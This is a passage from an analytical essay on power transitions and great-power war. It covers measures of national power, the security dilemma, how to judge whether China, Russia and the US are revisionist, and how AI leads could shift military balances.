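Supporters of power transition theory give a simpler answer, that the United States was satisfied with the British-led order. It shared Britain's political traditions and profited from trade that the Royal Navy protected. But in the Americas it made revisionist demands and backed them with threats, and in 1898 it went to war with Spain. If we call it satisfied because it did not fight Britain, no peaceful overtaking could count against the theory. A fair test would have to measure American satisfaction in 1895,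 before anyone knew the outcome.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union in the 1980s looked like the kind of declining power that Copeland considers dangerous. It was roughly equal to the United States in military strength and had only one serious rival, while its economy was slowing with no obvious remedy. Yet it retreated rather than attack. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops. The next year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and in 1990 he accepted a united Germany inside NATO. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991.

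He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, cite the end of the Cold War as a relatively peaceful power shift and a reason to hope for another. They expect nuclear deterrence and the growing influence of smaller states to make a major war between the United States and China unlikely, though they don't rule out intense crises or a large war over Taiwan.

Nuclear weapons can explain why the Soviet Union did not attack the United States, but not why it gave up Eastern Europe. It had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and by 1989 it had many more warheads than it did then. Gorbachev believed that the empire was more of a burden than a benefit and that reform at home needed calm abroad. A different leader might have held on for longer and killed many people in doing so, as the use of force in Lithuania in January 1991 suggests.

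The settlement over Germany also dealt with the commitment problem directly. Germany agreed to limit its armed forces to 370,000 and provided about 15 billion Deutschmarks in grants and credit, mostly to rehouse departing Soviet troops.

### Who overtook whom?

All these tests depend on how researchers measure power. Many use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project. A state's score is the average of its shares of the world's military spending, soldiers, population, urban population, iron and steel production, and energy use.

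The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* points out that the Soviet Union overtook the United States on the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) in the late 1960s, and that China drew level in 2004. A researcher who uses CINC therefore finds a peaceful Soviet overtaking, which counts against power transition theory. But Soviet economic output never came close to America's, so if power is measured by output, there was no overtaking and the theory correctly predicts peace.

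Kadera and Sorokin (2004), in *Measuring national power*, also prove that changes in the group of states being compared can make CINC show overtakings that never happened, hide real ones or shift their dates. Take a simplified version of CINC that averages each state's share of the group's soldiers and steel. Suppose state A has 60 soldiers and makes 30 tons of steel, while B has 40 soldiers and makes 50 tons. If a third state, C, joins the group with 120 tons of steel and no army, A's score falls from 48.75% to 37.5% and B's from 51.25% to 32.5%, so A appears to overtake B although neither has changed.

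| Method | A's score | B's score | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of shares, A and B only | 0.49 | 0.51 | B |
| Average of shares, with C | 0.38 | 0.33 | A |
| Geometric mean, A and B only | 0.47 | 0.50 | B |
| Geometric mean, with C | 0.30 | 0.32 | B |

A overtakes B when C joins the group, although neither A nor B has changed. C's steel makes both states' shares of steel small, so their shares of soldiers now determine the ranking. Kadera and Sorokin recommend the geometric mean, which here means multiplying each state's two shares and taking the square root. This keeps the ratio between A and B the same whichever other states are in the group.

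The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) and total output are both gross measures. They count what a country has without subtracting what it must spend to feed, police and defend its people. The net resources that remain can't be observed directly, so a common proxy multiplies a country's output by its output per person. By Maddison's estimates, China produced almost twice as much as Britain in 1870, but Britain's output per person was six times China's, so Britain scored about three times higher on the proxy. Britain had defeated China in two wars in the previous thirty years. The proxy is crude and would rank a small, very rich state surprisingly high, but it avoids treating a huge, poor population as a military asset.

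The choice of measure also affects when China is judged to overtake the United States. China's output passed that of the United States in the 2010s after adjusting for China's lower prices, but not at market exchange rates. In *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022) built their own index and ran 29 scenarios, in 26 of which China overtook the United States before 2060, most often in the early 2040s. On the net measure, the United States remains well ahead. Anyone who warns of a dangerous overtaking has to say which of these dates they mean, and whether the leaders concerned use the same measure.

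### How likely is another great-power war?

*Great power conflict*, a research profile from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from a rate of about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years, which implies a 2 per cent chance each year. If that rate had still held after 1945, the chance of going 80 years without such a war would have been about 20 per cent (0.98^80), so the long peace could be luck.

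This result depends on a narrow definition of great-power war. The RAND study of leaders' predictions examined ten such wars between 1853 and 1953 alone, the last of them in Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other. If wars had continued at that rate, the chance of none since 1953 would be less than one in a thousand, so luck would be a poor explanation. RAND's period begins and ends with a war, which inflates the rate, but the contrast shows that the disagreement over whether war has become rarer is partly about which wars to count.

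Forecasters combine such base rates with judgement about current rivalries. The forecasts that 80,000 Hours collected from the platform Metaculus date from 2023.

| Event | By | Probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any war between great powers | 2050 | About 33% | Author's judgement, using base rates, models and forecasts |
| A major great-power war | 2100 | 45% | Historical rate, lowered in case war has become rarer |
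| A world war with over 10 million deaths | 2050 | 20% | Metaculus |
| War between the United States and China | 2035 | 17% | Metaculus |
| War between China and India | 2035 | 19% | Metaculus |
| War between the United States and Russia, with at least 1,000 battle deaths | 2050 | 20% | Metaculus |

The estimates are hard to reconcile. If the risks of an American–Chinese war and a Chinese–Indian war were independent, the chance of at least one by 2035 would be 33 per cent, the same figure 80,000 Hours gives for any great-power war by 2050. The questions use different definitions of war, and some definitions include border clashes that few historians would call great-power wars. The profile also converts its 45 per cent chance by 2100 into a 22 per cent chance by 2050, although a constant yearly risk would give about 19 per cent.

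The main disagreement is over how much weight to give the decades since 1945, and better arithmetic would not settle it. Suppose the yearly risk of great-power war either is still 2 per cent or has fallen to 0.5 per cent. After 80 years of peace, someone who thought the two equally likely in 1945 should put the chance of a war between now and 2050 at about 18 per cent, while someone who began 90 per cent sure that the risk was still 2 per cent should put it at about 31 per cent.

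## How can rivals tell whether a state is revisionist?

A government that sees a rival buying tanks cannot tell from the tanks alone whether the rival plans an attack or fears one. Promises of peace help little, because a state planning a conquest would make them too. Unlike historians, rivals have to judge a rising state's aims before they see whether it fights. They can mistake a status-quo state for a revisionist one, or the reverse.

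### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explained how two status-quo states can become enemies. One buys weapons to protect itself, which leaves its neighbour less safe. The neighbour cannot be sure what the weapons are for, so it buys its own, and the first state now faces a new threat. This security dilemma can arise even if neither side is greedy or foolish.

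Its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: even status-quo states arm heavily and may strike first | States alarm each other, but each can be safe without a much larger army |
| **They look different** | States can spot an aggressor early, though a status-quo state may also want offensive weapons | Safest: status-quo states buy defensive weapons, and a state that buys offensive ones reveals its aims |

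According to *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024), an advantage for the attacker leads revisionist states to attack more often, because they are more likely to succeed, and may lead status-quo states to attack out of fear. The two types are therefore hardest to tell apart by their behavior when attackers have the advantage, which is also when mistaking one for the other is most dangerous.

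Few weapons are purely defensive. In 1973 even Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles supported an attack.

### Two opposite mistakes

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) sets out two models of how a rival responds to firmness. In the deterrence model, the rival is a revisionist that tests its opponents' resolve, so concessions encourage it to demand more and firmness keeps the peace. In the spiral model, the rival is a frightened status-quo state. Firmness confirms its fears and leads it to arm further, while reassurance calms it. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the security dilemma as the rational basis of the spiral model, because a state can have good reason to fear its neighbour's weapons.

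Britain and France made the first mistake at Munich in 1938, when they treated Hitler as a man with a limited grievance. The United States came close to the second in autumn 1950. As American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, Washington assumed China would believe its assurances that it had no designs on Chinese territory. China attacked instead, and the war lasted until July 1953. Denny Roy of the East-West Center writes in Asia Times that perhaps the crucial reason was Mao's fear that his new regime could not survive the political pressure of an American ally next door.

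A government that does not know which kind of rival it faces has to weigh the two mistakes against each other. The costs in this example are invented:

| Policy | Rival is revisionist | Rival is status-quo |
|---|---|---|
| Stand firm | Deterred: 0 | Frightened into an arms race: 20 |
| Conciliate | Encouraged to take more: 60 | Reassured: 0 |

If r is the probability that the rival is revisionist, the expected loss is 20 × (1 − r) from standing firm and 60 × r from conciliating. Standing firm is the better policy when r is above 0.25, so a government might reasonably stand firm against a rival that is probably not revisionist. But if an arms race between nuclear powers could also cause a loss of 60, the threshold rises to 0.5.

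Governments can defend a border firmly while offering trade or limits on weapons, so they do not have to choose one policy for everything. The calculation also treats the rival's aims as fixed, although threats can change them.

It is hard to learn from a mistake of this kind. If a government stands firm and its rival arms, the result can be read as ambition under the deterrence model or as fear under the spiral model. In 1956 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, found little reassurance even in a large Soviet troop cut, since the men could make weapons instead. Minran Liu of the University of Queensland describes the same problem in the debate over China in *We want to know what China wants* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). Observers can take China's military expansion, its anger at American deployments and even its fear of containment as signs of ambition. Liu asks those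 who do so what evidence would change their minds.

Chinese leaders reason about the United States in much the same way, inferring hostile intentions from its military power and alliances, according to *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* (Scobell and He, 2026). In a 2024 Tsinghua University survey, 87.5 per cent of Chinese respondents believed that the United States aimed to contain China's development.

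### Tests of a state's aims

The best-known list of indicators is in *Is China a Status Quo Power?* (Johnston 2003). Johnston asked whether a state joins the institutions that set international rules, whether it obeys the rules, and whether it tries to change them in ways that defeat their purpose. He also asked whether its leaders want a radical redistribution of power and whether they act on that wish, using military force as an important tool. Chinese behaviour at the time looked more status-quo than many commentators claimed.

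These indicators can conflict. A state might obey trade rules while preparing to seize an island. Cooley and colleagues therefore separate discontent with the international order from discontent with the military balance. Oriana Skylar Mastro of Stanford also distinguishes what a state wants from how it plans to get it. In Stanford APARC's *Problems with Revisionism*, she says China wants to change what international institutions produce, but works through those institutions to do it.

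How a state handles territorial disputes probably predicts war better than which organisations it belongs to. Taylor Fravel calls this a key indicator in *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2007), because states have fought over territory more often than over any other issue.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd asks how a status-quo state could prove its aims. It needs a gesture that a revisionist would lose too much by imitating, but that it can make without losing too much itself. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a status-quo state, which could then spend less on its army, and 20 to a revisionist, which could catch its rival off guard. The gesture must then set the status-quo state back by less than 10 and a revisionist by more than 20.

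| Gesture | Cost to a status-quo state | Cost to a revisionist | Which would make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising peace | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Cutting a few units | 2 | 8 | Both |
| Giving up most offensive forces | 6 | 25 | Only the status-quo state |
| Disarming almost completely | 30 | 60 | Neither |

Only the third gesture distinguishes a revisionist state from a status-quo one. A revisionist would lose more by making it because its plans require those forces. Kydd thinks Gorbachev's concessions worked this way. The troop cuts Gorbachev announced in December 1988 included six tank divisions stationed in Eastern Europe, which the Soviet army would have needed to attack the West.

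A status-quo state that fears attack may not dare to give up as much as a costly signal requires, so the absence of such a signal does not prove bad intentions. Restraint by a rising state is also weak evidence of good intentions, because even a revisionist state gains by waiting until it is stronger.

### China

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) argue in *What Does China Want?* that China is a status-quo power with limited aims, whereas most American officials and many scholars think it wants to dominate Asia and displace the United States. Kang et al. analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping for phrases such as "struggle" and "no intention to replace the United States". They found that China's leaders are concerned mainly with domestic stability, sovereignty and foreign trade. They also argue that China's main territorial claims date from the nineteenth century or earlier,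 so its demands have not grown with its power.

One objection to judging China's aims by its statements is that a revisionist state would say the same things. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, writes that the data show what China says it wants, which may not be what it actually wants. The newsletter Pekingnology defends the method by arguing that Beijing teaches the same message in schools and party training, which makes it harder to contradict later. The message would then be something like Kydd's costly signal. But a government that controls the press can change the message, and Chinese schools also teach that Taiwan must be reunited with the mainland, which makes it harder for leaders to give up that goal.

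A reader commenting on the newsletter's post suspected that official discourse would look very similar whether or not China sought hegemony. If a status-quo China had a 95 per cent chance of using such language and a revisionist China had a 90 per cent chance, someone who began at even odds should raise the probability that China is a status-quo state only to 51 per cent.

Critics also question how the texts have been read. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting references to "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing uses when it attacks American policy. They add that China takes more risks as its capabilities grow, even if its goals are old. Roy agrees that most of the claims are inherited, but says China now enforces them much harder, with military bases on artificial islands and pressure on Taiwan. Because China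 already claims so much, it can expand a long way without making new claims. In *All roads lead to Taiwan*, Wang (2026) sees China's coercion in the South China Sea, kept below the level that would provoke a military response, as preparation for seizing Taiwan.

China's record in territorial disputes is better evidence than its speeches for Kang and colleagues' view that it is a status-quo power. By Fravel's count, the People's Republic had 23 such disputes after 1949 and offered compromises in 17, which meant giving up some of the land it claimed. But most of those compromises settled land borders, and the remaining disputes include those in which China has been least willing to compromise.

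Much of the disagreement about whether China is revisionist is over what counts as the status quo. Kang and colleagues count Taiwan among the places that the rest of the region has agreed are Chinese, so in their view China can want Taiwan and still be a status-quo power. But Taiwan has its own government and army, and Beijing reserves the right to use force to change that. If "status quo" means who controls the territory now, China is revisionist over Taiwan. Its aims there are weak evidence of whether it would go on to attack the Philippines or Vietnam, as some American strategists fear.

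Each side can also see itself as defending the status quo. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced arms sales to Taiwan worth $11 billion, the largest package ever. Supporters of such sales want to deter an invasion. Scobell and He report that Beijing sees the growing security ties between the US and Taiwan as an attempt to change the status quo by tacitly supporting independence.

The wider claim that China wants to replace the United States as the leading power is much harder to establish. Judged by Cooley and colleagues' questions, China appears to want a different military balance in the western Pacific, but its attitude to the rules is mixed. It belongs to most major international organisations, but in 2016 it rejected a tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. A state may also want dominance without being willing to fight for it. In *Hedging on Hegemony*,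 Walt (2025) thinks China would like to be the hegemon of Asia but would probably fail if it tried.

China could be dangerous even if its concerns are mainly domestic. Scobell and He argue that its leaders act largely to protect their rule and national unity, and see themselves as responding to American hostility. When the United States imposed tariffs of 125 per cent in April 2025, China retaliated despite the harm to its own economy, partly because its leaders could not risk looking weak at home. They might reason the same way about Taiwan.

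### Russia

Russia is the easiest of the three to classify. It annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in September 2022, during its full-scale invasion. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Predators on the Frontier* (2016) described Russia's actions in eastern Ukraine as "probing", meaning small but bold military moves to test how far the United States would go to protect exposed allies.

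Scholars still disagree about why Russia invaded Ukraine. John Mearsheimer blames NATO's expansion, which he thinks Moscow saw as a threat to its survival. Others point to President Putin's July 2021 essay, which claimed that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, the alliance's land border with Russia roughly doubled, yet Russia kept its main forces in Ukraine. That counts against the idea that fear of NATO was the main motive, though Russia had few troops to spare from the war.

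Russia's motive affects what might end the war in Ukraine. A promise to keep Ukraine out of NATO could satisfy Russia if it is acting out of fear, but not if it wants to rule Ukraine. Whatever its motive, Russia is revisionist in conduct because it has used force to change borders.

### The United States

Theorists tend to treat the United States as a status-quo power, which the blog Duck of Minerva calls an unsurprising bias in a field centred on that country. According to Stanford FSI, Mastro points out that the United States was revisionist after 1945, when it built much of today's system of international institutions.

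The case for calling the United States revisionist again has grown much stronger since Donald Trump returned to office. Cooley and Nexon argued in *Trump's Antiliberal Order* (2025) that a second Trump presidency would speed the decline of the liberal order. In January 2025 Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and he refused to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland and the Panama Canal. In January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro.

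By Johnston's indicators, a state that behaved this way would look less status-quo than China did in 2003. But leaving an organisation is very different from conquering territory, and Trump said in January 2026 that he would not take Greenland by force. That September, the United States, Denmark and Greenland reached a security deal, according to CFR. The United States still defends the existing distribution of territory in much of Europe and Asia. It has been revisionist in the Western Hemisphere and on trade, but mostly status-quo over Taiwan, so a single label for the whole country would mislead its rivals.

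### When military systems look civilian

Arms control could help a status-quo state prove its aims, but only if its rivals can check that it is complying. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this is hard for some technologies. When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need detailed access to tell them apart. If the state also uses the technology widely, that access exposes military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

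Nuclear technology is outside the dead zone because states keep it in a small number of specialised facilities, so an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. AI is inside the dead zone because the same model might plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army, and checking its use could require access to algorithms, training data and deployment plans.

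AI could also move other weapons into the dead zone. Warships have crew quarters and other features that help outsiders recognise them, but an AI-piloted warship would not need those features. A state could put missiles on an autonomous cargo ship that looked like any other.

Vaynman and Volpe think governments can prevent some of this through policy. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put missiles in remote, hardened silos to protect them from attack, while civilian space agencies kept their launchers above ground to carry heavier loads. Together these decisions made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, though neither was meant to help arms control.

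They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to create such differences deliberately. Military AI systems might carry cryptographic watermarks, run on special chips or separate networks, and keep records of their decisions that people could understand. Auditors would check for these features. States outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI, much as buyers of nuclear technology must accept safeguards. Companies might join to avoid losing customers. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

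The cartel would show rivals which AI systems were military and which weapons used them, but not what a state planned to do with them. A watermarked targeting system could help defend a coast or support an invasion, so rivals would still face Jervis's problem of telling offence from defence. A state could also leave the watermark off a system it wanted to hide, so the audits would be essential.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that members would be tempted to cheat, and they think an agreement is possible only if no state can keep a secret lead for long, the advantage from cheating is limited, and the rules do not expose companies' secrets. The scheme is therefore most feasible if AI leads are small and brief, which is also when rivals would have the least to fear from a hidden system.

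## How far and for how long could AI change relative power?

An AI lead is a military or economic advantage that a state gains by using better AI or by adopting AI faster. Most comparisons of countries in AI rank their best models, but a better model makes no difference in a war until the armed forces, or the factories that supply them, use it. Adoption may take years, while a rival may need only months to build a similar model.

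### From a model to an advantage in war

| Step | What outsiders can measure | What causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| A better model | Test scores, computing power used in training | Shortages of chips, electricity or researchers |
| A military or industrial use | Prototypes, trials, contracts | Engineering, safety testing |
| Adoption at scale | Units equipped, people trained, factory output | Procurement rules, training, rivalry between services |
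| An advantage in war | Losses and ground taken, once there is a war | The enemy's countermeasures |

The evidence gets weaker further down the table. Researchers can test a public model within hours of its release, but nobody can observe in peacetime how two armies that rely on AI would fare against each other. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a similar list to judge whether a technology is revolutionising warfare. It looks for changes in military systems, operations and organisation as well as in the technology itself.

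*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with senior figures in national security, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, compared the armed forces to someone sitting before a feast with his jaw wired shut. Pruet and his co-authors work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so they have some reason to stress what AI could do. Yet they accept that it has not yet changed the foundations of national power. They roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million processors dedicated to AI, which could in a single day produce several times as much text as all the books ever written. Either the models are not good enough yet, or nobody has worked out how to use so much output. Factory owners had a similar problem with electricity, which they at first used only to replace their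 central source of mechanical power.

Fearon describes the later steps in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. If AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories and settle many details of production, and the armed forces would have to make many more decisions about how to use the drones. The people making these choices want different things and know things that others don't. Fearon argues that more intelligence cannot remove this obstacle, because economists have proved that no procedure can always combine people's preferences fairly or get them to reveal what they know. But the proofs only rule out a perfect procedure, and an army could still gain an advantage from one that is better than its enemy's.

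### The gap between the United States and China

In January 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, while the best American models are closed. The gap between the two countries is therefore also roughly the gap between open and closed models, and other countries' armies can get a model about as good as China's.

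Epoch's estimate comes from an index of general tests, so it does not measure how well a model finds targets or breaks into a network. It also leaves out how much AI each country can run. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. It has changed the limits several times, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed.

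Chips matter after training too. Pruet and colleagues explain that models can solve many problems they otherwise couldn't if they have enough computing power to reason for longer. If two states had the same model but one had ten times as many chips, it could run ten times as many copies or give each copy far more time on a hard problem. The other state might then lag far behind in what it could do with the model. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether computing power will become a decisive resource for national power.

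A lead of several months in models can also matter less than a difference of two years in adoption. Suppose an American company builds a model that can coordinate air defences, and a Chinese company matches it seven months later. If the American armed forces take eight years to put it into service and China's take six, China will have the better air defences for 17 months. If the Americans take six years and the Chinese eight, the American lead will grow from seven months to 31.

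China's leaders might therefore be content to come second in building models. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in the same collection as Fearon that they could adopt a "fast follower" strategy, letting American companies go first and expecting to put the technology to better use. According to RAND (2026), China's armed forces treat AI as central to "intelligentization", one of Xi Jinping's top priorities, which serves their goal of matching or surpassing the American military by the middle of the century. That plan runs for decades, so a seven-month delay in getting a model would hardly affect it.

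### How faster research could stretch a lead

The comparison changes if AI speeds up military research. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it otherwise would in a century, while navies would still be receiving submarines designed for the old rate of progress.

Suppose two states start with equally good military science. One gets AI that multiplies its rate of progress by ten, and the other gets the same AI seven months later. By then the leader has made 70 months of ordinary progress and the follower seven, so the follower is 63 months behind, or just over five years. The gap then stops growing because both advance at the same rate, and the follower reaches each new discovery about six months after the leader.

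The lead keeps growing if the follower is also slower. If a chip shortage limits the follower's research to a fivefold speedup, it will be more than ten years of ordinary progress behind after another year. Secrecy could have the same effect, since a follower that cannot study the leader's models or hire its researchers has to discover more for itself. AI that improves the next generation of AI could widen the gap further. Pruet and colleagues cite two widely read essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, which examine how rapid progress could turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage.

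The tenfold figure is an assumption, and it may be much too high for research that depends on experiments. An AI system can propose a new sonar in an afternoon, but engineers still have to build it and test it at sea. Fearon expects the quickest results where most of the work is solving a computing problem, as with some drugs and vaccines. Weapons also have to go into production, which is now the slowest step. Fearon suggests that AI's most important military effect may be to make one state's defence industry far more efficient than any other's, which would shorten that step.

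### Sudden power or slow diffusion

Arguments that AI could greatly shift relative power usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, describes two ways AGI could change the balance of power. It might suddenly produce "wonder weapons" that give the first state to have them a decisive advantage, or it might cause a broader shift, for example by making one economy grow much faster than the others.

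A wonder weapon could change a state's chances of winning a war within months, while the effect of AI-driven economic growth would depend on its rate. If two economies start out equal and AI raises annual growth in one of them from 2 to 5 per cent, that economy will be about a third larger than the other after ten years. If AI raises growth to 30 per cent, as some enthusiasts expect, it will be more than three times as large after five years. In Powell's model the speed of a power shift matters as much as its size, so growth of 30 per cent would be much more dangerous.

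Who benefits would depend partly on how many states have AGI. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight scenarios, built around whether AGI development is centralised or decentralised. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States while others trail behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens its rivals, above all China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction. Development in 2026 looks more like "Cold War 2" than "The New '90s", because Chinese companies are releasing open models that are months behind the best American ones. That could change if the strongest developers pulled ahead.

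There is more historical support for slow gains. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies had done more to make carriers the centre of a fleet. Few other states could afford to follow, so the advantage of having carriers lasted for decades, though it did not go to Britain.

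Horowitz applied this theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He compares AI to the combustion engine, because it can improve many weapons without being a weapon itself. If companies develop most AI for civilian customers, rivals should get it fairly quickly, so early leads should be short. Early leads should last longer if the most useful military systems have no civilian equivalent.

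Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this was because the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, which helped it spread machine tools and mass-production methods through many industries. He expects AI to affect national power in the same way, over decades, and thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread it. If he is right, the seven-month lag in models is weak evidence of which country will gain more.

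Both theories draw on technologies that could not help with their own adoption. AI can write software and teach people to use it, so it may spread faster than electricity or machine tools did. Consumers have taken it up quickly. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a little over three years later Pruet and colleagues reported that about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models. But an officer, unlike a consumer, needs permission to reorganise a brigade around a chatbot. Mueller, who does not expect AGI before the 2030s, assumes that major economies and armed forces will need more than a few years after it arrives to integrate it widely.

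### Four military competitions

How much AI changes the outcome of a war also depends on the kind of fighting it favours. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) studied this for RAND in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, dividing warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against dispersed command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They draw on a mathematical model of attrition, historical cases, and results from computer science about problems that no computer can reliably solve in time.

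For quantity and quality they used the Lanchester square law, which dates from the First World War. It measures a force's fighting strength as

quality × number²

A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to destroy. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND researchers give the example of the Me 262, Germany's first jet fighter, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51. Three times as many P-51s would have matched it, since 3² is 9. The researchers think a ninefold advantage is about the most any state could hope for against a sophisticated rival.

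ScienceBlog illustrates the law with 300 excellent jets against 950 simpler drones. If each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, but the result is sensitive to small changes:

| Drones | How they attack | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | All at once | Drones | 304 drones |
| 850 | All at once | Jets | 99 jets |
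| 950 | In three equal waves | Jets | 238 jets |

The law assumes that every aircraft can join the fight from the start. If the drones have too few bases, or if jamming splits them up, having more of them helps much less.

AI affects this contest mainly through cost. A robotic aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or trained pilot, and an air force can keep it in storage for years like a missile. By one estimate, a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost about two-thirds as much as 300 jets. In the past, a state that relied on numbers usually had to spend more than a rival that relied on quality. Such a state may now be able to spend less, which would hurt the United States if it kept buying small numbers of very expensive aircraft.

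Many analysts expect AI to make the battlefield transparent by combining data from satellites, radar and intercepted signals. The RAND researchers think it may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching. They describe "fog of war machines", AI systems that would control swarms of decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops while no satellite was overhead. Combining data from many sensors belongs to a class of problems called NP-hard, for which nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. A hider can try to create the hardest cases with cheap decoys. But a finder rarely needs a perfect answer, and an army that could pick out 70 per cent of the real launchers would do a lot of damage.

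The researchers expect AI to change command the least. Units at the front and their headquarters each know things that the other does not, and AI can help both make better use of what they know without giving either the full picture. Armies should therefore keep mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local commanders decide how to reach them, rather than rely on a single central planner or on swarms that decide everything for themselves.

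In cyber conflict, attackers now have an advantage because they need only one flaw among millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. RAND researchers think AI could reduce this advantage by helping programmers remove flaws before they release software. But an enemy who took over a defender's AI security system could gain access to the whole network. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides but does not predict which side AI will favor. Timing may matter more than the eventual balance, because a state that could find flaws quickly would have an advantage for as long as its enemies ran old software.

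Fearon also points out that commanders can never be sure the enemy has not already hacked their systems. If both sides have this worry, starting a complicated operation becomes riskier, which slightly favours peace. A state that could clear its own networks of intruders while disabling its enemy's communications would have much less to worry about. That could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while, though Fearon does not know whether it is realistic.

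### Attack and defence on the ground

Once more than one state has advanced AI, Fearon expects it to help the defender in conventional war. An army trying to take territory has to cross open ground in view of the enemy, so better surveillance and more accurate fire harm the moving side more. Attackers can use the same technology to suppress the defence, but Fearon sees no reason why AI should favour the attacker. He also mentions smarter mines that a defender could control remotely.

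His two examples are Ukraine, where the early use of drones helped slow the Russian advance, and Nagorno-Karabakh, where it helped Azerbaijan conquer territory. In Ukraine both armies have large numbers of drones, which can spot and hit vehicles well behind the front, and since late 2022 neither side has gained much ground without heavy losses. In Nagorno-Karabakh, in the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces that had few comparable drones and no good defence against Azerbaijan's. The drones destroyed Armenian armour, artillery and air defences, and within six weeks Azerbaijan had retaken much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s.

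The two wars fit Fearon's argument if the technology favors the attacker while only the attacker has it, and the defender once both sides do. Two cases are too few to establish this pattern, and the wars differed in many other ways, including the size of the armies and the foreign help they received.

They are also evidence more about drones than about AI. The defence analyst Paul Scharre visited Ukraine in 2024 and reported that most drones on both sides still had human pilots. Scharre explains in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that such drones depend entirely on the communications link to the pilot, so an enemy can defeat them by jamming it. AI that let drones find their targets on their own would remove that weakness for both attackers and defenders.

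An attacker may still benefit at the start of a war. Fearon gives the example of China attacking Taiwan and using AI-guided missiles to disable American forces in the western Pacific, which are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. The United States could make its missile forces much harder to find by putting them on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, but that would take time. A lead of a year or two could therefore matter a great deal if it came before the defender had adapted.

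*Offset X Evolved* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, argues that greater transparency favours the defence but also makes preemption more likely. These effects can coexist. Even if conquest were difficult for both sides, each might have the motive for preemptive war that Fearon's model describes if striking first could destroy many of the other's launchers.

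## What would an AI lead do to revisionist and status-quo powers?

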